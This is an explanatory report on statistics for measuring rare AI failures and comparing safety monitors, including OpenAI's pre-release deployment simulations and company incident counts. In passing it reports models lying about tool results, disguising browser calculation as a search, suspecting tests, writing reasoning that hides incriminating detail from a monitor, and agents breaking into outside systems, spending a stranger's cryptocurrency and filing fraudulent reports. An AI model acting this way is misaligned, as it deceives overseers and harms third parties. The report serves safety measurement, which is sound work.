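Suppose two models' true failure rates are 2 and 1 in 100,000. If each estimate can be off by a factor of three, the worse model's estimate can be anywhere from 0.7 to 6 in 100,000 and the better model's from 0.3 to 3, so the better model could easily look worse.

ALE's estimates on the short coding tasks were typically off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If two estimates had independent errors of this size, a halved failure rate would usually appear as anything from a tenfold reduction to a 2.5-fold increase. A comparison would have 80% power only if the true rates differed about tenfold. These figures are slightly too pessimistic, because some of the apparent error comes from chance variation in the direct counts.

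A comparison of two estimates can be more accurate than either estimate if both are wrong in the same direction. In ALE, the estimates for the original and fine-tuned models come from the same batch of answers. Dividing one by the other cancels any error in the amplified failure rate and leaves e^s.

An error in the slope also affects the ratio between two failure rates less than it affects the rates themselves. Suppose that fine-tuning halves the failure rate from 2 to 1 in 100,000, and that the amplified rate is 10% for both models. If the line is straight and each step in α doubles the rate, the amplified model is about 12 steps above the original. If the estimated slope is 10% too steep, both estimated rates will be more than two times too low, but their estimated ratio will be 2.1 instead of 2.

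This works only if the line has the same slope near the original and fine-tuned models as it does 12 steps away. Reichherzer and colleagues don't report how accurate the ratio is, but it can be checked roughly against their figures for five coding tasks. Each row compares an earlier and a later stage of the same safety training.

| Coding task | Reduction by direct count | Reduction by ALE | Error in ALE's reduction |
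|---|---|---|---|
| Checking login tokens | 13-fold | 11-fold | factor of 1.1 |
| Choosing an encryption key size | 80-fold | 52-fold | factor of 1.5 |
| Handling search patterns | 150-fold | 92-fold | factor of 1.6 |
| Loading data files | 43-fold | 73-fold | factor of 1.7 |
| Setting up encryption | 33-fold | 125-fold | factor of 3.8 |

The errors cancel only partly in the ratio. For data files, ALE overestimated the earlier rate and underestimated the later one, so the ratio is further off than either rate. Chance variation in the direct counts could explain much of the error for data files, since one count includes only five failures, but it can't explain the factor of 3.8 for encryption.

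All five reductions are also much larger than a halving. An error by a factor of 1.7 hardly matters when the true reduction is 43-fold, but it could make a halving look like a reduction of 15% or 71%. None of the other studies described here shows that errors cancel well enough to detect a halving. Researchers could test this with two models that fail on about 0.1% and 0.05% of answers, since they could confirm the difference by counting failures in only about 47,000 answers from each.

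Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could support a choice by using them to predict which of two Claude models would find the more effective attack on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. Even when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were wrong about a fifth of the time.

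ALE's shared slope also exists only for two models on the same line, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. Comparing two kinds of safety training would need separate amplifications, with partly separate errors. Comparing two filters on the same model is more promising, because researchers could check one set of weighted answers against both.

Weighted ensemble sampling may be the best way to measure a rare failure rate, because researchers can change the definition of a failure after sampling the answers. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story so that the true rate rose more than sixfold. When they reused their earlier answers to estimate the new rate, the estimates were off by 1% to 14% on average. Estimates were about 60% too low when the reused answers came from two methods that steer sampling towards the original failure. But they didn't compare filters.

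### Failures the altered model doesn't produce

Safety training can change the kind of failure as well as the rate. In the data-file task, the benchmark was meant to catch code that loads files unsafely. In the direct counts for two later stages of training, all 13 failing programs used the safe loader but mishandled an error message, which the benchmark also counted as a failure. The amplified model almost never wrote programs that failed this way. Importance sampling on ALE's own batches therefore gave an estimate 11 times too high for one stage and 24 times too low for the other. ALE's extrapolation was close for one stage and eight times too low for the other. The close estimate may have been partly luck, since ALE had extrapolated from different failures.

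Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, and they need a very accurate judge to recognise it. In the customer service example, a typical harmless answer has a weight slightly above 1, because the original model gives harmless answers more often than the altered one. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a batch of 1,000, the estimated failure rate rises by more than 1 in 1,000, which is over 100 times the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using programs to check the code, but no program can check as reliably whether medical advice is dangerous.

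Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time, and the prompt can affect that rate more than the safeguard does. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A safeguard that halves the failure rate on one prompt may therefore not halve it on others, even if the first result is measured perfectly.

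## How can tests of forecasts tell monitoring schemes apart?

A better monitor makes a company's incident record look worse, so the company can compare two monitors more fairly by testing their forecasts. Each monitor gives every conversation in the same set a probability of going wrong. The company then finds out which conversations did go wrong and checks which monitor's probabilities were closer to the outcomes.

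Both monitors make forecasts for the same cases, so a change in use or reporting can't favour one of them. But better forecasts only help the company decide where to look, and incidents fall only if someone acts on the warnings. Many monitors also produce a suspicion score instead of a probability. For those, the company first has to work out from past cases how often conversations with each score went wrong.

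### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the monitor's probability that a case will go wrong and the outcome, which is 1 if it went wrong and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the monitor gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose monitor A gives a conversation a 20% chance of going wrong and monitor B gives it 5%.

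| Outcome | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation goes wrong | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Average if one in five such conversations goes wrong | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

B scores better on any conversation that goes well, but A has the better average because its 20% forecast is correct. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

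Scores without this property can systematically favour the worse forecast. Earthquake researchers used to rank forecasts with a score modelled on betting pools. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) tested this score on a case where the true probability of an earthquake was known to be 0.1% in each of 10,000 areas. One forecast was exactly right and the other was three times too low. When they scored each against a reference forecast that was five times too high, the betting score favoured the wrong forecast a third of the time and almost never favoured the right one.

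The Brier and log scores can also disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event that happens once in 1,000 times. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400, because zero is closer to the truth in absolute terms. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. The true probability still gets the best Brier score on average, so Jewson goes too far in wanting meteorologists to abandon it. For safety monitors, though, the log score is usually the better choice, because calling a dangerous case impossible is a worse mistake than overstating its risk by a factor of two and a half.

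An infinite penalty would let one overconfident forecast decide the whole comparison. A company can prevent this by setting a floor in advance, such as one in a million, and raising any lower probability to it. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, note that the floor makes the log score improper. With a floor that low, this should rarely matter.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

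Even two equally good monitors will have different average scores by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, named after the two economists who proposed it in 1995, checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For each case, the company subtracts one monitor's score from the other's. If d̄ is the average of these differences over n cases and σ̂ is their estimated standard deviation, the test statistic is:

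DM = √n × d̄ / σ̂

If the monitors are equally good on average, this value lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a value outside that range is significant at the 5% level. To have 80% power, the company needs about 7.85 × (σ/δ)² cases, where δ is the true average difference and σ is the true standard deviation.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations go wrong. One monitor gives every conversation a 0.1% probability of going wrong, and another gives every conversation 0.2%. Under the log score, the 0.2% forecast does worse by 0.00100 when a conversation goes well and better by 0.693 when it goes wrong. The 0.1% forecast is therefore ahead by an average of 0.00031 per conversation. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.0219, about 70 times larger than the average, so telling the forecasts apart takes about 40,000 conversations, including about 40 incidents.

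Each of these two monitors gives every conversation the same probability of an incident, so the test depends only on the number of incidents. If there are fewer than 58 in the 40,000 conversations, the 0.1% forecast scores better.

Suppose a third monitor can pick out the dangerous conversations. It gives 1% of conversations a 5% probability of going wrong and the rest about 0.05%, and both probabilities are correct. Overall, 0.1% of conversations still go wrong, but half of the incidents are in the small group.

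| Comparison by log score | Average difference | Standard deviation | Conversations needed | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% against always 0.2% | 0.00031 | 0.0219 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Picking out the dangerous 1% against always 0.1% | 0.00163 | 0.0889 | 23,000 | 23 |

The test needs only about 23 incidents to show that the third monitor beats a constant forecast that has the overall rate exactly right. About 91% of the monitor's advantage comes from the 1% of conversations it singles out. It gives these 50 times the constant forecast's probability of an incident, so it scores better when one of them goes wrong. With the Brier score, the same comparison would need about 62 incidents.

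The figure of 23 incidents can't be compared directly with the 70 needed to detect a halved incident rate, because 23 incidents show only that one monitor is better informed, not that one practice is safer. But a company choosing between monitors can learn a lot from a record too short to compare safeguards.

### How often the test gives no answer

Small samples are often not enough to tell even very different forecasts apart. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 areas, one of 0.1% and one a third as high, and calculated how often the comparison would favour either. If the higher forecast was right, ten areas had earthquakes on average, and the result was inconclusive 70% of the time with the log score and 79% with the Brier score. If the lower forecast was right, both scores were inconclusive about 85% of the time. When the higher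 forecast was right, the scores hardly ever favoured the lower one, so the main risk was an inconclusive result.

The normal approximation behind the Diebold–Mariano test is also rough when incidents are few. In simulations with a real earthquake forecast for Italy, Serafini and colleagues found that the approximation worked acceptably for the log score, with 95% intervals containing the true difference at least 88% of the time. They advise against using it for the Brier score. A company with a few dozen incidents should therefore simulate its own comparison before relying on the 1.96 threshold.

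Comparing forecasts can take many cases even when the events are common. In a simulation published in the Metaculus Journal, which is run by a forecasting platform, Bosse compared a perfect forecaster with several noisy ones on questions whose true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise won about 24%.

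### When bad cases come in bursts

All these figures assume independent cases, but an attack that spreads online can make one monitor do badly on many conversations in a row. The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for this with a larger estimate of the variance. One version, described by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, is:

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − j/J) × γⱼ, summed over j from 1 to J

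Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the score differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences that are j cases apart. If the same monitor tends to score better on neighbouring cases, the covariances are positive, σ̂ grows and the company needs more cases.

In this version, J is the fourth root of the number of cases, rounded down. Economists usually have a few hundred quarterly or monthly forecasts, so J is 3 or 4. For 40,000 conversations, J is only 14, so the correction would miss most of a burst that lasted all day. A company could fix this more simply by averaging the score differences within each week and treating each week as one observation.

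Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, include a test of this kind in their software and show that the correction can determine whether a difference is significant. They compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a simple no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original Diebold–Mariano statistic was 2.79, which is clearly significant. When they divided the quarters into five blocks and used the block averages, the statistic was 2.15, below the 2.78 needed for significance with five blocks. Three other methods designed for short records also showed no significant difference. They recommend relying on these methods when the results conflict, because the standard test gives too many false positives in short records.

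### Why scoring only the disasters rewards alarmists

When people judge monitors by whether they flagged a serious incident in advance, they favour whichever monitor raises the most alarms. The table gives log scores for the monitor that picks out the dangerous 1%, the constant forecast, and an alarmist monitor that gives every conversation a 90% chance of going wrong.

| Monitor | Average score on incidents only | Average score on all conversations |
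|---|---|---|
| Picks out the dangerous 1% | 5.3 | 0.0063 |
| Always 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| Always 90% | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The alarmist scores much better than its rival when only incidents are counted, but worse by a factor of hundreds when all conversations are included. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They demonstrated it with a deliberately bad forecaster that always added the same large amount to the best possible forecast. Its average error over all cases was about four times that of the best forecast, but its error on the highest 5% of outcomes was smaller than the best forecast's.

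This happens because weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. If only the cases that end in incidents are scored, a forecaster does best by giving every case a probability of 100%. Courts and newspapers often judge forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, but the scientists won their appeal.

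A company can still focus on dangerous cases if it selects them using information it had beforehand. For example, it could compare the monitors on all conversations to which either gave a probability above 1%, regardless of the outcome. Some proper scores emphasise extreme events, but Lerch and colleagues found that they generally gave no more power than the ordinary log score. The total difference in log score between two monitors is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Kaur uses to measure evidence from red-team tests. When one of the two forecasts is exactly right, a test based on that ratio is the most powerful possible.

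### Checking the results as they arrive

The Diebold–Mariano test requires the company to decide in advance how many cases to include, but a monitor produces new results every day, and engineers will want to look at them. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated comparisons of two equally good forecasters over 600 forecasts. When the researcher also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, an ordinary test at the 5% level gave a false positive 12% of the time.

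E-values solve this problem by measuring evidence as the winnings from a bet. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. The company starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that its old monitor is at least as good as the new one. After each case, it multiplies the stake by that case's e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. The company can therefore stop the test as soon as the stake reaches 20.

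Suppose the new monitor gives certain conversations a 5% chance of going wrong and the old one gives them 0.1%. By the log score, the two monitors would tie on average if 1.27% of these conversations went wrong. Under Henzi and Ziegel's method, a bet that the true rate is 5% then works as follows:

- If a conversation goes wrong, the stake is multiplied by 5/1.27, or 3.9.
- If nothing goes wrong, it is multiplied by 95/98.73, or 0.962.

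If five of the first 100 such conversations go wrong, the stake grows to about 24, enough to reject the hypothesis. If these conversations are 1% of all traffic, collecting 100 of them takes only about 10,000 conversations in total.

The test is so quick partly because its hypothesis, that the old monitor is at least as good in every case, is easy to reject. Few people would believe it anyway. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every seventh day and much worse on the other six. The same kind of test could give strong evidence in favour of the worse forecaster.

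Choe and Ramdas therefore test which forecaster is better on average, and give a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that they update after every case. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of being right at every moment at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one moment chosen in advance. They used the confidence sequence to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. It took about 10,000 games to show that the betting odds had been better on average.

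A test has less power if it lets the company check the results at any time. Under Choe and Ramdas's formula, the company would typically need about 44,000 conversations and 44 incidents to show that the monitor that picks out the dangerous 1% is better on average than a constant forecast. That assumes the company has tuned the test to the right answer in advance. The Diebold–Mariano test needs about half as many, but only if nobody stops it early. Henzi and Ziegel also found lower power than with ordinary tests in their simulations, though the two approaches mostly agreed on real rain forecasts for four airports.

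Delays raise the amount of evidence a test requires, because a company may have to place many more bets before it learns the outcome of the first. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes one solution for monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead. It splits the forecasts into 12 series, so that each series has only one open bet at a time, and averages the highest stakes that the series have reached. This average has to reach about 135 instead of 20. The threshold rises with the number of rounds that pass before an outcome arrives, so if reviewers take two weeks to judge a conversation, the company should place one bet a week instead of one on every conversation.

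Sequential tests can also show when a monitor stopped working well. Grob and colleagues tested whether the probabilities in inflation forecasts matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred. One group of models was badly overconfident for the United States during the financial crisis and for the euro area during the inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed such episodes, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A monitor could similarly fail for a few weeks when attackers find a new method.

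### The incidents nobody looked for

Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but a company often learns that a conversation went wrong only because a monitor flagged it and someone then read it. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they won't count the incidents that the monitor misses.

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents. The company's current monitor, A, flags 500 of them. A new monitor, B, flags 700, including 400 of the 500 that A flags.

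| What reviewers read | Incidents they find | A's apparent catch rate | B's apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Only what A flags | 500 | 100% | 80% |
| What either monitor flags | 800 | 63% | 88% |

If reviewers read only what A flags, A looks perfect and B looks worse, even though B catches more incidents. The 300 incidents that only B catches count as false alarms. Any company that tests a new monitor against its existing records will have this problem.

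If reviewers read every conversation that either monitor flags, the company can rank the two monitors correctly and get the ratio of their catch rates right. But both monitors will still look better than they are, and their log scores can still be misleading. If reviewers never find the 200 incidents that both monitors missed, the company will treat those conversations as safe. The monitor that gave them a lower probability of being incidents will then score better on them, when it should score worse.

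A random audit can correct this. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is a tenth of the unflagged conversations, each sampled conversation counts ten times in the average score. Some conversations should have a higher chance of selection, such as those on which the monitors disagree most. The company then weights each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection.

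To compare the monitor that picks out the dangerous 1% with the constant forecast, reviewers could read all the flagged conversations and a random tenth of the others. The test would need about 30,000 conversations instead of 23,000, but reviewers would read only about 3,200 of them (about 300 flagged and 2,900 from the random sample).

This calculation assumes that the monitor's forecast for unflagged conversations is right, and the audit has to check that too. If 5% of flagged conversations go wrong, the monitor would score worse than the constant forecast only if more than 0.29% of unflagged conversations went wrong, nearly six times the rate it forecasts. Reviewers could rule that out with 95% confidence if they read about 1,600 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and found at most one incident. If the monitor's forecasts are right, it has about an 80% chance of passing this check.

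A company can find out which monitor is better with a much smaller audit than it needs to estimate what share of incidents either one catches. That share depends on how many incidents the monitor misses. If 0.05% of unflagged conversations go wrong, reviewers have to read about 200,000 of them to find 100 missed incidents, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 10%.

A company can have an AI model judge the conversations that people don't read, but it must correct for the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows that simply filling in the missing outcomes with an imperfect model's predictions makes an e-value invalid. The paper's corrected version remains valid and keeps good power if the predictions are accurate enough. The company still needs people to check some of the conversations, but it can learn more from each check.

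Human reviewers raise false alarms too, and these can easily outnumber the real incidents in an audit of unflagged conversations. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent incident the audit finds, which takes little time because there are so few.

If a monitor stops the conversations it flags, its false alarms can go unnoticed, because nobody sees how those conversations would have ended. When comparing monitors, the company should judge conversations by evidence the monitors can't change, such as the user's request and the model's draft reply.

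## How well did a developer's forecasts of misbehaviour match real use?

The methods for comparing monitors can also compare forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after its release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did this with about 1.3 million conversations. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate in real use. But for its main test model, assuming no change from the previous model also typically gave estimates within that factor, and 20 categories of misbehaviour were too few to show which approach was better.

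### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur in real use.

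This gives the new model the same mix of requests that users send and makes the test hard to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The dataset excludes business customers, chats with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

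Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are other behaviours, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4, they compared the simulation with two rival forecasts:

- The no-change forecast assumes that each category keeps the rate it had with GPT-5.2.
- The difficult-prompts forecast uses OpenAI's standard test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, the researchers fitted a line between three earlier models' failure rates on the test and in real use, then read off a rate for GPT-5.4. Only nine categories had such a test.

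### The frozen forecasts and their score

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The test scores each forecast in each category by its average log score over the real replies, where lower is better. It then subtracts one forecast's score from the other's in each category and averages the differences. If the two forecasts were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every combination and counts how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them meet this condition, so p is 24/512, or 0.047.

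| Forecasts | Wins against no change | p | Wins against difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers made both corrections after seeing the outcomes, and each made their method look worse. One fixed a mistake in the difficult-prompts forecasts, and the other fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. They say readers should not treat the final 0.047 as confirmatory.

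That one wrong number accounts for the simulation's entire average lead over the no-change forecast on April 20. When a forecast is half the true rate, the log score penalises it 100 times as much if the true rate is 300 per 100,000 as it does if the true rate is 3 per 100,000. A few common failures therefore largely determine the average.

### A weak rival and a strong one

The simulation and the no-change forecast were both more accurate than the difficult prompts, so the simulation's advantage over the prompts is less impressive than it looks. On the nine shared categories, the no-change forecast's average advantage over the prompts was 95% as large as the simulation's. The difficult prompts were far off on non-violent crime, for example. GPT-5.4 passed every one in that category, which led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

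These five categories show how mixed the results against the no-change forecast were.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | Simulation | No change | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hate | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast a rate 21 times too low, its largest error for GPT-5.4. Chance can't explain the gap, since 200,000 replies would include about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. They concluded that most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real ChatGPT. With a perfect copy of that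 environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The reported correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates is 0.91 across three releases. This is not conclusive, because some failures are over 100 times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets this right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the reported figures give 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

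The simulation can, however, predict whether a rate will rise or fall, which the no-change forecast can't do. Over three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so for seven (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* highlights this result but leaves out the comparison with the no-change forecast.

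The two methods differed on only five of the 13, and the simulation did better on all five (two-sided p = 0.06). Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had passed every difficult prompt, so the test using those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong.

### Why 700,000 conversations count as 20 trials

In a test of which forecasting method is better in general, each category of misbehaviour counts as one trial, and GPT-5.4 provides only 20. Collecting more conversations makes the rate for each category more precise but doesn't add categories.

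The simplest test is to count wins and calculate how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. The last column shows the chance of a significant result if the simulation's true win rate across categories is 70%.

| Comparison | Simulation's wins | Two-sided p | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, all categories | 11 of 20 | 0.82 | 42% |
| No change, rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 0.23 | 11% |
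| Difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 0.51 | 20% |

The formula for comparing incident counts also works for wins and losses. If the simulation's true win rate is 70%, the comparison needs about 47 categories for 80% power. With 20 categories, the simulation would have to win 80% of the time to give the same power.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, because large changes matter most to a developer. But they chose those 11 because their rates turned out to change by at least 1.5-fold, so the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that much in all of them. If half of a forecast's errors are smaller than 1.5-fold, whether or not a rate changes, it will beat the no-change forecast in at least half of these categories and lose to it in at least half of the others. The simulation's median error was about 1.5-fold,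 and it beat the no-change forecast in 3 of the other 9 categories. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it does well.

Even 47 categories may be too few, because their errors are related. One flaw in the simulated browser can make several forecasts wrong at once. Freezing forecasts for three releases would give 60 results, but if the simulation underestimates a category in one release, it may well do so again in the next.

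The same data are much better for comparing two models. Detecting that a rate has halved takes about 70 flagged replies across both models. With 200,000 simulated replies from each, the older model's rate must be at least about 23 per 100,000. Ten of the 20 categories were at least that common in GPT-5.4's real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages.

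Each conversation also counts as a trial in the search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. If there were up to ten new kinds that common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The researchers found none. The weak point is their assumption about what the audit would detect, because it has only one real example behind it so far, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

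### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models each write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use across 19 categories.

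For the three most recent models, the average error was roughly threefold. Across all five, 95% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on the public WildChat dataset had an average error of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but usually can't tell whether a new model has halved the rate of one.

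The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. WildChat is also a poor source for such failures, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

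### What agreement between two audits can show

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri results ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

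Each model counts as one trial, so there are 11 trials. That is enough to rule out luck, since 11 independent models would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.99 for the correlation. But several of the models are successive versions from the same developer, and scores on both tests improved over time. Any two tests on which newer models do better will rank old and new models similarly, so comparing models released at about the same time would be a stricter check.

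The agreement shows that the ranking depends little on whether the prompts are real or invented, but not that either test predicts serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They don't know which explanation is right, and a correlation between overall scores can't distinguish between them. Comparing WildChat results with Petri's scores for severe failures alone would help to do so.

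The study also had no real-use data for other developers' models. Its judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism.

### Later forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy, and warned that the company's estimates sometimes had significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. To build a track record, a developer has to keep the old version of its simulation running long enough to score its forecasts.

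For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. It predicted 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, about two would still appear to have changed.

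One prediction passed a rough check. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the clearest result so far. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 past coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. If the tasks are independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,000 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the reduction in flagged attempts from Sol to Astra is roughly 30% to 69%.

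Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but the reduction is slightly larger without those tasks. The monitor's reliance on the models' written reasoning is a bigger concern, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra would be no safer than Sol. OpenAI could test this by having a second monitor judge both models by their actions alone.

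## Can incident records rank AI companies by safety?

OpenAI could compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it gave both models the same tasks and watched them with the same monitor. Incident records from different companies come from different tasks and different monitors, so even a highly statistically significant difference between them may not reflect a difference in safety.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic looks safer on these counts, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003) if each of the 23 incidents had been equally likely to come from either company.

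A second list gives the opposite result. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The same test on these counts gives p = 0.0003 in OpenAI's favour.

### Why the two lists disagree

METR included every incident that a public document described individually and in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards describe many such incidents, and 13 of the company's 21 come from the card for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The 21-to-3 split therefore mostly reflects how much each company had written about its models' misbehaviour.

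OpenAI's list of 19 incidents and Anthropic's list of four cover different kinds of event. All four of Anthropic's are break-ins, while OpenAI's include an agent that spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports. Anthropic has also reported less serious misbehaviour, but in its system cards, where METR found it.

OpenAI used to do the same. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards. The company also acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI refers to about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names as "the wiki incident", but another company could reasonably have counted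 them differently.

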